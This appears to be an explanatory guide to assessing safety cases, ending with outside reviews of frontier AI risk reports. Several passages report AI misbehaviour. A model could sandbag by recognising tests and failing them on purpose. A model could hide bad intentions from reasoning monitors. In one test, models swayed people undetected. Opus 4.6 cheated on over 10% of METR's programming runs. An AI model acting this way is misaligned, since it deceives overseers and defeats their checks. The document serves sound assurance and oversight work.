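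The requirement for exceptional stealth depended on the further premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If so, an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the very best humans to cause such harm. The company's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for the premise, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. They looked for counter-examples and settled on two.

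On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In each case, one bad change got through the ordinary controls without anyone having to hide anything.

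Knight Capital is the weaker example because it lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as their threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, and one could object that a saboteur cannot count on such a mistake getting through. The CrowdStrike failure is still enough to refute the premise as written, because the premise was about what humans under oversight can cause.

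### Weighing the evidence

The reviewers asked whether the test tasks measure the ability in the claim, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether doing badly on them shows that the model would lack the ability in real use. They also asked whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They gave grades in words because exact probabilities would have been highly subjective.

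Two of the five stealth tests were the most informative. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other, it had to get prohibited content past an automatic monitor. A third test was a long strategic task, which a model could fail just because it plans badly. The last two provided little evidence about stealth in particular.

In nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests, the model had to notice that it could not finish its task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted the eleven as about three different tests. Counting them as eleven is the same kind of mistake as counting 299 images of 30 welds as 299 trials.

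For both abilities, the tests gave moderate support for the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show the ability on tasks like those tested. They gave only weak support for the claim the argument depended on, that the model lacks the ability in deployment.

The two reviewers who did the weighing said it forced them to look at the evidence from several angles, but that the outputs "were not directly useful". They recommend it if time permits. An assessor with little time could probably get most of the benefit by asking the third question, about real use, for each main result.

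### Recording the doubts

By this point the assessor will have a list of defeaters. Barrett and colleagues list about 20, each labelled with the claim it challenges and many with a suggested remedy. To its credit, Google DeepMind had already named half of them, for example that an AI may act too fast for its human overseers. But it then stated that the case would hold for the near future, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable. An assessor should ask the builder either to remove each doubt or to say who accepted the risk and why.

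A bare list of doubts soon becomes hard to use, because people forget why a doubt seemed serious or how the team settled it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each doubt, with 16 criteria drawn from 46 papers. The card covers who raised the doubt and how, which version of the system it applies to, why it matters, what the builder did about it, what risk remains and what would reopen the question. It also keeps the exchange between the two sides, including rejected arguments, so that later assessors can see what has already been considered. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems but have not yet studied whether they help reviewers.

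Keeping a record of the doubts from the first reading is also useful. When the six reviewers went back to theirs at the end, they found several points they had never developed. One was that the company treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, although a model might have it in part.

### Writing a counter-case

In a counter-case, the reviewers join their strongest doubts into an argument of their own, because a list of 20 doubts doesn't show which ones would defeat the case. The Gemini review contains three counter-cases.

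The first is that the tests cannot establish inability. It combines six arguments, any one of which would be enough if strong. The most basic is that a model with enough stealth and awareness to be dangerous might also recognise a test and fail it on purpose, which is called sandbagging, so low scores alone can't show that it lacks those abilities. Google DeepMind acknowledged the problem, but the reviewers found no measures against it. The reviewers also object that testing a model from the outside can never show a failure rate low enough for a system that could do severe harm.

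The second is that the company relied on human oversight without saying who reviews what, how fast anyone can step in or who can shut the model down. The comparison with human employees is also weak, because an AI can produce more work than people can check, and many copies of it will share the same flaw. People who watch an AI get tired of alerts and come to trust it. In one of the company's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected.

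The third is that testing a product is not enough without assurance of the organisation behind it. The reviewers ask how the company controls changes to the model, who checks that the testing software works, who can veto a release and whether the people doing the safety work are competent. Lord Cullen made a similar complaint about the inspections of Piper Alpha.

All three objections are that the company has not justified its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm. This kind of objection is easier to write. The welding company's pilot, in which the classifier missed six of 40 defects, would support a stronger objection, that the claimed miss rate is false.

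The demands in the first counter-case are very high. The reviewers write that the company gave no "proof" that sandbagging was absent. Elsewhere they make a fairer request, asking the company to say what it did to draw out the model's best performance. The second counter-case seems the most useful, because the company could answer much of it by describing its oversight.

### The report and the builder's reply

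The final report should explain the analysis and recommend what to do with the case. Barrett and colleagues had no power to accept or reject Google DeepMind's case and gave no formal verdict. They found gaps that would be important in a case supporting a deployment decision, but said the gaps reflect the state of the field. They also praised the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument. The praise was partly tactical, since they worry that criticism could discourage developers from publishing. They recommend that a case name the organisation as its author, because it is uncomfortable to criticise the work of named employees.

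Google DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the project began and had the chance to comment on a draft near the end. The published review does not record whether it commented or what it said. A formal assessment should print the builder's reply beside each finding so readers can see which points are still in dispute.

### When to send a case back

Most of the serious problems were evident from the first reading, at least once the team combined its notes. The reviewers then spent much of their time supplying what was missing, such as the system model and the hazard analysis. They write that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case and asked for this material before continuing.

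Before going further, an assessor should check that the case states its claim and describes the system, the environment and the hazards, and should send it back if any of these is missing. Without a description of the system, for example, the assessor can't tell whether the tests cover it, and most findings from the later steps would be obsolete once the builder revised the case. Smaller gaps, such as one undefined term, can go to the builder as questions while the review continues.

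Barrett and colleagues end with a long list of what developers should supply. The main items are as follows.

| Subject | What the developer should supply |
|---|---|
| Argument | The decision it supports, each claim with its evidence, the assumptions, the known doubts, and the strongest and weakest parts |
| System | The exact version, and what it includes besides the model: tools, memory, monitors and people |
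| Environment | Who will use it, for which tasks, with what access and under what oversight |
| Safety engineering | A hazard log, the routes to severe harm, a severity analysis, risk targets, a plan that links each requirement to a test, and the remaining risk |
| Tests | The full design, the instructions and tools given to the model, the thresholds and how the developer chose them, the human comparisons, and any measures against sandbagging |
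| Operation | Sample logs, failures and near misses, and evidence that the stated controls were really in use |
| Validity | How long the case holds and which changes would end it |

Ideally, trusted reviewers could also run tests themselves. If the developer has to keep some material secret, it should say that the material exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to reviewers it trusts.

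Most of this takes a developer little effort, because it must already know who uses its model and how it ran its tests. Risk targets and figures for the remaining risk are much harder to produce. The reviewers ask for numbers here, although they declined to put numbers on their own judgement of the evidence.

### How far one review can be trusted

The review is a useful model of the procedure, but it is only one review of one case. No second team reviewed the case, so we don't know whether other reviewers would have given the same grades. Robin Bloomfield, who helped design the review, also helped invent Assurance 2.0, the strict method it used. Some of the findings, such as departures from the method's notation, matter only to people who accept that standard, but the missing system description would be a fault under any standard.

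The review also involved no real dialogue with Google DeepMind, which may well have an unpublished hazard analysis and description of its oversight. The evaluation group METR had more contact with Anthropic when it reviewed that company's risk reports.

Outside reviews matter more in this field because other checks are rare. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on safety cases about AI alignment and notes that none of it had gone through formal peer review.

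### Language models as authors and checkers

Cases can be far longer than Google DeepMind's. Yu and colleagues say that one for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Language models might do some of this work. Adelard includes writing safety cases among the possible nuclear uses of generative AI, and researchers have tried using models to write cases, suggest defeaters and review cases.

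According to *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026), most methods that use a model to draft assurance cases rely on what the model learned in training instead of the product's own documents. The resulting arguments have the right form but may be unsound or may not match the product. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) warns that model-drafted cases could also be difficult to tell from human-written ones. An assessor should therefore ask which parts a model drafted, and read the cited documents to check that they support the text.

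Finding defeaters looks like a safer use of a model. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, points out that a doubt invented by a model creates false doubt rather than false confidence. Three reviewers assessed 171 model-generated defeaters and found about 5% beyond repair. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and adopted about 32% of its suggestions. About 23% of the defeaters in that study came only from people and about 30% only from the model, so each found some that the other missed. But the practitioners had to read and discard about two suggestions for every one they kept, and an assessor may stop searching too early after seeing a long list.

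It is harder to say which defeaters are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, looked at how two experts had rated the same model-written defeaters on three points: what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The values ran from −0.02 to 0.44. The lowest is less dramatic than it looks. The experts gave the same mark to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%, but because both usually gave the top mark, chance alone would have produced 57%:

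(0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to predict the ratings. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.84. However, they trained it on defeaters the experts had agreed about, which were presumably the easier ones. The ratings also depend mostly on how specific a defeater is, so a precise doubt about something trivial could score well.

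Yu and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025 as reviewers of four small published cases. They asked for reviews based on each of the four stages in the GSN standard, with three kinds of instructions and five runs of each, for a total of 960 reviews. The models sometimes helped, as when DeepSeek-R1 noticed that nothing supported a claim that an infusion pump's designers had dealt with the danger of an overdose. But the models also referred to parts of a case that did not exist and missed duplicate labels they had been told to list. When they scored the cases, their agreement with one another was close to chance (kappa −0.16 to 0.15). Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers still have to refine the results.

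One member of the research team graded all 960 reviews without a complete list of the faults in the cases, so the study can't show how many faults the models missed. Today's models are much stronger than the four it tested, so its error rates are probably out of date.

The most sceptical assessment is a NASA paper, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025). It found 14 works that proposed such uses, eight of which included a study of whether the idea worked. None of the eight convinced Graydon and Lehman, who call the tools "experimental". Some studies asked a model questions about notation, but the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce a published argument, which it might have seen in training. Their examples were also small academic ones that lacked much of what a real aircraft needs.

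They also object that an engineer who used to write the argument now supervises a tool that writes it, and nobody knows how well people do that. They fear the tool will tempt people to skip the thinking, which is the hard part and, they believe, impossible to automate. The claim that it can't be automated is harder to defend now that models are much more capable. The concern about supervision still holds, because better drafts can make people check less carefully. They also suggest comparing the tools with a simpler alternative, such as giving reviewers a checklist of common defeaters.

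A convincing test would plant known faults in a full-size case and compare reviewers who have a model, a checklist or neither. None of these studies did that. An assessor can still reasonably use a model to look for more defeaters after the human reviewers have written their own lists. Practitioners in Viger's study found a model especially useful as a check after a first pass. If the builder drafted the case with a model, the assessor should use a different one, since the same model may overlook the same things again.

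## Deciding how much confidence a case deserves

At the end of a review, the assessor uses the argument, the list of defeaters and the builder's replies to decide whether to accept the case, accept it with conditions or reject it. Some researchers want to base this decision on a calculated probability that the top claim is true. The calculation is useful because it shows how quickly small doubts add up.

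### How doubts add up

Suppose the top claim needs ten supporting claims to be true, and the assessor is 95% confident in each. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the assessor doesn't know how they are related, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 50% if no two claims can be false together, because the ten doubts of 5% then add up, and 95% if the claims are all true or all false together.

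To guarantee 95% overall, the assessor would need 99.5% confidence in each claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) did a similar calculation for a small part of a case about whether a frontier model could enable new kinds of cyberattack. That part rested on seven judgements, each of which needed about 99.3% confidence for that part to reach 95%. One judgement was that the company would take its model offline within a day if the safety claim proved false, and it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure of that.

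Bayes' theorem shows how far a piece of evidence should change an assessor's confidence. Suppose an assessor is 50% confident in a claim and then sees a result that has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The new confidence is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If the result would occur with probability 0.8 when the claim is false, confidence rises only to 0.45 / 0.85, or 53%. The welding company's first test was weak in this way because its labels came from the same films the classifier read.

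A second result as strong as the first would raise confidence from 75% to 90%, but only if the second test does not share the first test's weaknesses. An assessor who started at 20% confidence would reach 43% after the first result.

### Choosing a formula

Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, used to recommend the first two calculations above, multiplying confidences or adding up doubts. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either for general use, because both give very low results for any large case. A builder who split an argument into more careful steps would usually get a worse score.

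They now choose a formula based on how the supporting claims are related. The table shows the results of their formulas for three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the claims are related | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relationship unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| All needed, each depends on the ones before | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the second and third once the earlier ones hold | 76% |
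| Each covers a separate, equally important set of situations | Average | 85% |
| Each supports the same conclusion, but they overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the same conclusion, with independent doubts | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

Depending on the formula, the result can be anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, so the choice of formula can matter far more than whether a claim deserves 85% or 87% confidence.

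Averaging confidence across hazards is easy to misuse. If an assessor is 95% confident that each of ten equally important hazards is under control, the average of 95% is a reasonable estimate of how likely the system is to cope with whichever hazard arises. But if the hazards are independent, the assessor's confidence that all ten are under control should be only about 60%.

The new method can also give implausible results. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. Multiplying the 5% and 10% doubts leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. They then multiply this by their 90% confidence that the two methods are different enough, which leaves about 90%. Adding the analysis has therefore lowered confidence from the 95% that testing gave alone, although it can't have made the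 test results worse.

### What practitioners do

Most practitioners don't calculate a figure for their confidence. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases, most often for cars, aircraft or defence. The interviewees averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, but the researchers recruited them through their own professional networks, so they may not be typical.

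All 19 participants used some form of peer review. Five described a strict version in which the reviewer checks at each step of the argument whether the smaller claims support the larger one. In another kind, reviewers mainly check spelling and notation, so readers learn little from a statement that "the case was peer reviewed" unless it specifies what the reviewers checked. One participant thought people relied on peer review too much.

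Nine used checklists, which they drew from standards such as UL 4600 or from their own experience. Checklists work well for finding missing topics but less well for judging whether the argument about a topic is good.

Twelve people looked for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety case. One had worked at an organisation that had already written safety cases for several releases of its product. When it first searched for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had never noticed, about a dozen of them hard to fix. The main difficulty is knowing when to stop, because there is always another doubt to think of.

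Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as the absence of doubt, so confidence grows as the builder eliminates doubts. Goodenough and colleagues have also proposed reporting it as a count, such as 18 of 20 defeaters (reasons for doubt) resolved. The count is easy to understand but treats all defeaters as equal, so a team could improve its score by listing trivial ones. Researchers also disagree about whether removing a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it to what it was before anyone raised the doubt.

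### Bayesian networks and belief functions

Only two of the 19 had used a numerical method on a real system. The two main families of numerical methods are Bayesian networks and methods based on Dempster–Shafer theory.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing affects the probability of another. Software calculates how evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the others. These networks are useful when claims share a cause. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers use the same specification to write a program and a test oracle, which decides whether each test result is right. If the specification is wrong, the program and the oracle are probably both wrong, and the tests may pass anyway. A network can represent this link, but a formula that treats the claims as independent ignores it.

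Bloomfield and Rushby report that an incorrect program would pass the tests 33% of the time, but the probabilities they print give about 14%. The discrepancy barely affects their point, because they describe their inputs as "plucked from the air" and care more about the relationships between them than their values. But it shows how easily a wrong figure can go unnoticed, since 33% looks as plausible as 14%.

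Dempster–Shafer theory separates disbelief from ignorance. A probability of 50% could mean that strong evidence points both ways or that there is no evidence at all. An assessor using the theory might assign 0.6 to "the claim is true", 0.1 to "the claim is false" and 0.3 to "don't know". Belief in the claim is then 0.6, and its plausibility, which is what belief would become if all the ignorance were resolved in the claim's favour, is 0.9. If a second, independent source assigns 0.5 to "true" and 0.5 to "don't know", the standard rule multiplies each pair of assignments, discards the pairs that conflict and rescales the rest. The pairs that support the claim total 0.75 and the conflicting pair is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the combined belief is 0.75 / 0.95, or about 0.79. Researchers have proposed many other rules for combining sources, and they can give different answers.

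Of the 19 practitioners, 13 had a negative opinion of numerical methods and one had a positive opinion. The critics thought that the methods might not work, that experts could not put reliable numbers on their judgements, and that a number with no basis is worse than none because people trust numbers. One asked how a team could defend "86% confidence" to a regulator. Most of the critics had never used these methods on a real system, so the interviews don't show how accurate the methods are. The supporter had found it useful to show experts a calculated figure, even a wrong one, and ask them to correct it. That may help people who struggle to produce a number, but it may also pull their answers towards the calculated figure.

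### Counter-examples and replies

In the best-known test of numerical methods for quantifying confidence, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA examined 12 methods. They tried to reproduce each method's published example, then changed it slightly to see whether the result still made sense. Nine methods produced implausible results. Of the other three, two had no reproducible published example, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for this kind of test.

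One counter-example to a method based on Dempster–Shafer theory involves a system with 21 hazards. There is good evidence that the builder has controlled 20 of them, but the evidence for the other strongly suggests a problem. The method still rates the support for overall safety at 0.765, compared with 0.801 when the evidence for all 21 is good. If the analysts describe 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the score falls to 0.079, although the system and the evidence are the same.

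Another method includes the assessor's confidence that the list of hazards is complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered this confidence from 99.9% to 0.1%, the resulting confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. A third method scores a hazard log on questions such as whether someone independent checked it and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Two engineers known to be incompetent could get a very high score by checking each other's work, because the method gives credit for having information on competence even if that information is unfavorable.

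A counter-example does not show that a method is usually wrong, but Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on the people who propose a method. They found that only two of the 12 methods came with any empirical support. For one, 13 of 21 safety experts surveyed agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. The other was tested in an experiment with 31 master's students. Its ratings differed from the students' by about as much as the students' own ratings differed when they repeated the task. However, the experimenters had used the students' answers to set up the method, which accounts for part of the agreement.

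Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these problems because an assessor uses it only after judging the argument sound. An assessor who saw the evidence against one of the 21 hazards would stop and send the case back. Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply the result by their confidence that the hazard list is complete, so a confidence of 0.1% would reduce the result to almost nothing.

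Bloomfield and Rushby are right about the hazard list. For the 21 hazards, however, the protection comes from the assessor's judgement that every claim is true, because the averaging formula alone would still hide the bad one. They call the regrouping example contrived, but how analysts divide hazards is often partly a matter of taste. A better answer is to weight each hazard by its share of the risk, as their general formula allows. Splitting one hazard into ten then leaves the result unchanged, provided the ten weights add up to the original weight and each part has the original confidence. Somebody still has to estimate the weights.

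Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. This example is a good reason to ask assessors what they mean by "high confidence", but it doesn't show that a calculated figure is accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby support their formulas with derivations and worked examples rather than a trial with assessors. They recommend using the numbers only in addition to the logical review, to compare arguments and decide where more evidence would help most.

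### A panel of language models

Every formula needs starting numbers, and these usually come from experts. The Delphi method is one structured way to get them. Experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett, Fox and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave the copies 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and ran up to five rounds.

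They first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's human forecasts, meaning they more closely matched how often events happened. Calibration is only part of accuracy. If 30% of the events happened, a forecaster who answered 30% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish the likely events from the unlikely ones.

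The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight published doubts about the cyberattack case would hold up. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around its training, 19%. When the researchers repeated the whole process ten times, the results varied by only a few percentage points.

This consistency, which Barrett and colleagues see as an advantage over human experts, could come from a shared mistake, because the 50 panellists are the same model with different instructions. The figures for seven of the doubts are also too close together to help a builder choose between them. The forecasting test is only indirect support, because a Metaculus question eventually has a known answer, whereas it may never be known whether "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure" was true of a particular company.

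Today's models are much stronger, so a new panel might forecast better. It would be more convincing if it combined different models with human experts, as the researchers suggest, and if someone tested it on old safety cases with known outcomes. For now, the estimates are most useful for starting a discussion, such as when the panel and the builder disagree sharply about a doubt.

### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

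On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, written only a year or two earlier. Haddon-Cave led the official review of the loss, and *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes the faults the review found in the safety case.

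The Ministry of Defence had paid the aircraft's manufacturer several hundred thousand pounds to write the case. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few people there knew the case existed. When officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, 40% of the risks were still open or not properly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case even had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page *The Nimrod Review*.

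The underlying error was to assume that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, as the review says in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. That record was weaker evidence than it looked because the fleet was ageing and flying more missions than before, and people had come to see its earlier fuel leaks as normal. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

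Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. The safety cases were long and obscure, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and were written to argue that the equipment was safe instead of to find out how it might not be. Lord Cullen had heard some of the same complaints at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector said auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground.

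Tim Kelly, who developed the drafting method for GSN, described several such faults in an article that Haddon-Cave recommends. In one, the builder claims that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cites a hazard log in which the real position is more complicated. In another, the builder explains away a design problem because a redesign would cost too much. An assessor can catch the first fault by opening the log, but catching the second may require someone who knows what the redesign would involve.

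Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued more generally in 2011 that safety cases tend to suffer from confirmation bias, a criticism that Cheng and colleagues cite. The search for defeaters in Assurance 2.0 is meant to counter this bias. If Leveson is right, even honest and competent people will write misleading cases. BlackBerry QNX, a software supplier, says that setting out to prove a system safe can be very dangerous, so it has traditionally prepared two assurance arguments.

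The usual remedy for bias in a safety case is to have someone argue against the case. Barrett and colleagues propose using challengers from inside the team, then from elsewhere in the company, then from outside it. They compare this to a trial, where the biases of the defence and the prosecution roughly cancel out, and cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. But the biases will cancel only if the challengers have enough time and access. A prosecutor has months to prepare and legal powers to obtain evidence, whereas an outside assessor may have a few days and whatever documents the builder supplies.

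Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls "invaluable" when used properly. In his review, he recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the armed forces write them with the people who operate and maintain the equipment. The writers should argue that the risks are under control and identify any that are not. This advice fits the causes of the Nimrod failure well, although his speech gives no evidence that cases written this way prevent more accidents.

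The Nimrod loss shows that a safety case can fail badly and give false comfort, but not that the aircraft would have been safer without one, because the design flaw dated back decades. A safety case's successes are harder to see than its failures. While writing its case, an offshore operator found pipework without emergency valves and repaired it, but nobody could say whether the repair prevented an explosion.

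Studies of practitioners cannot answer the question either. Diemert and colleagues list five earlier empirical studies of assurance cases, all interviews or questionnaires with between nine and 52 participants. In their own study, 17 of the 19 participants said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, and three had also seen it do harm on particular projects. These are the views of people who work on assurance cases, and they had no comparison with similar projects that did not assess confidence.

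Better evidence would be hard to collect, because serious accidents are rare and companies keep their cases confidential. Graydon and Holloway suggest building a historical record to see whether systems with higher assessed confidence have fewer accidents and incidents. Researchers could also count the design changes that result from writing and reviewing a case, since these changes are much more common than accidents. Until someone does this work, the best support for assurance cases is that they have sometimes led people to find and fix problems.

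### What a decision-maker should receive

Whoever approves a system rarely has time to read the whole case, and a single confidence figure can't replace it. A calculation that Bloomfield and Rushby describe shows what else the decision-maker needs to ask. The overall risk is

(confidence in the case × risk if the case is right) + (doubt about the case × risk if the case is wrong)

Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 1 in 100,000 a year if the case is right and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. With 95% confidence in the case, the overall chance is about 1 in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the case is wrong. Reducing the 1 in 100,000 figure to 1 in a million would hardly change the overall chance. Raising confidence to 99% would cut it to about 1 in 9,000. Limiting the damage if the case is wrong, for example by starting with a small trial, could help just as much.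 The numbers will usually be rough guesses, but the decision-maker should still ask what happens if the case is wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby also separate residual doubts that are negligible even in large numbers from minor ones that could add up. Ten unresolved warnings from a code checker might be acceptable, for instance, but not 100. If a doubt is significant by itself, the builder has to remove it or reduce the risk.

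For the weld classifier, the summary could fit on one page.

| Item | Entry for the weld classifier (invented) |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to use the classifier for routine inspection at this plant |
| Claim | In the stated operating conditions, inspection misses at most 3 in 100 defects of 3 mm or longer |
| Confidence | At least 90% from the tests alone, if the test defects and the inspectors' trial are representative |
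| Weakest points | Whether the test defects resemble real ones; whether inspectors will keep taking flags seriously after months of false alarms |
| Residual doubt | The tests include no examples of some very rare defects; ultrasonic checks on a sample of accepted welds may reveal them |
| Who accepted it | The plant's chief engineer, by name, with the date and reasons |
| If the case is wrong | A cracked pipe could enter service; the sample checks might find the problem only after several months |
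| Assessor's recommendation | Accept, provided the ultrasonic checks continue |
| Disagreements | One reviewer wanted a larger trial with inspectors |

Barrett and colleagues prefer to show executives diagrams rather than text. Software can colour each claim by how confident the assessors are, so that readers can quickly find the weak points. But Kelly warns that complex coloured diagrams can make people overconfident, so each weak point also needs a sentence that explains it.

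The person who accepts a residual doubt should have the authority to delay the system or pay for more work, and should not be the engineer whose test left the doubt open. If nobody with that authority will accept the doubt, the builder should treat it as unresolved and keep working on it.

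## Outside review of the most capable AI models

The weld classifier has one job in one plant, and its maker knows what an accident would look like. The same frontier model may write software for a bank, answer a patient's questions and work as an agent inside the company that built it, so nobody can write a complete list of its operating conditions. Its developer discovers much of what it can do only after training. The worst harms people fear, such as an AI undermining human control, have no precedent from which to estimate how often they might occur. The developer also holds nearly all the evidence, including the training data, the internal logs and the models it has not released.

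Frontier developers adopted safety cases largely through their own safety policies, in which they promised stronger safeguards once their models reached certain levels of ability. A developer can argue that a weak model is incapable of severe harm, as Google DeepMind did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For a stronger model, the developer has to argue that the model has no harmful goals or that safeguards would stop it in time.

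In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried out a case that combined these arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes it as practice for duties that the company's safety policy might later impose. The report concludes that sabotage risk, the risk of a deployed model acting on its own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to review the report.

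### The 2025 pilot

The pilot case had three main claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic then examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model quietly doing poor work on safety research or influencing decisions in a major government.

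METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared with METR: the full report, a draft review by another Anthropic team, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that the model was below one of its capability thresholds. The public version left out technical details of how Anthropic filters training data, trains its models and changes them between generations. METR thought publishing them would plausibly help competitors and that the public lost little from their omission. The only redactions that mattered to METR's verdict were estimates of how much computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 and some details of how its successor, Opus 4.1, differed. METR could not check the estimates directly.

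METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would depend on. One was that no training had silently reduced a relevant ability, and another was that Anthropic was not holding back anything its researchers would consider essential. Anthropic's answers remain private. METR wanted to check them by interviewing employees who had not seen the answers, but had managed only one interview by the time it published.

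Anthropic revised parts of its report after METR asked about training pressure on Claude's written reasoning. Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and monitors can read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

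METR agreed that the risk was low, largely because Opus 4 was not very capable. Its main reservation was that the model might act on bad goals, or recognise that it was being tested, without writing anything about it. METR considered this unlikely in such a limited model. An earlier draft of the review raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version has three significant issues and nine minor ones, because Anthropic had dealt with many of the others.

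### Two reviews of the Claude Opus 4.6 report

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic said it had removed four of the passages to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic and tell the public little more about the risk, although METR would have released part of one. The passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

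METR rated the quality of Anthropic's reasoning separately from its own agreement with each claim.

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | METR on the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| The training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Significant issues | Mostly |
| Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Yes |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
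| The model's limits make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing security and monitoring | Significant issues | Yes |
| Overall, the risk of catastrophe is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Yes |

The third claim is a side claim for the second, because a test that finds no bad goals is reassuring only if it would have revealed any that existed. METR expected models to recognise many of the artificial test scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how that affected the results. METR also knew of low-severity bad behaviour that the tests had not caught. For instance, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs on one set of long programming tasks. That was probably more than twice the previous model's rate, although METR did not compare the two rigorously.

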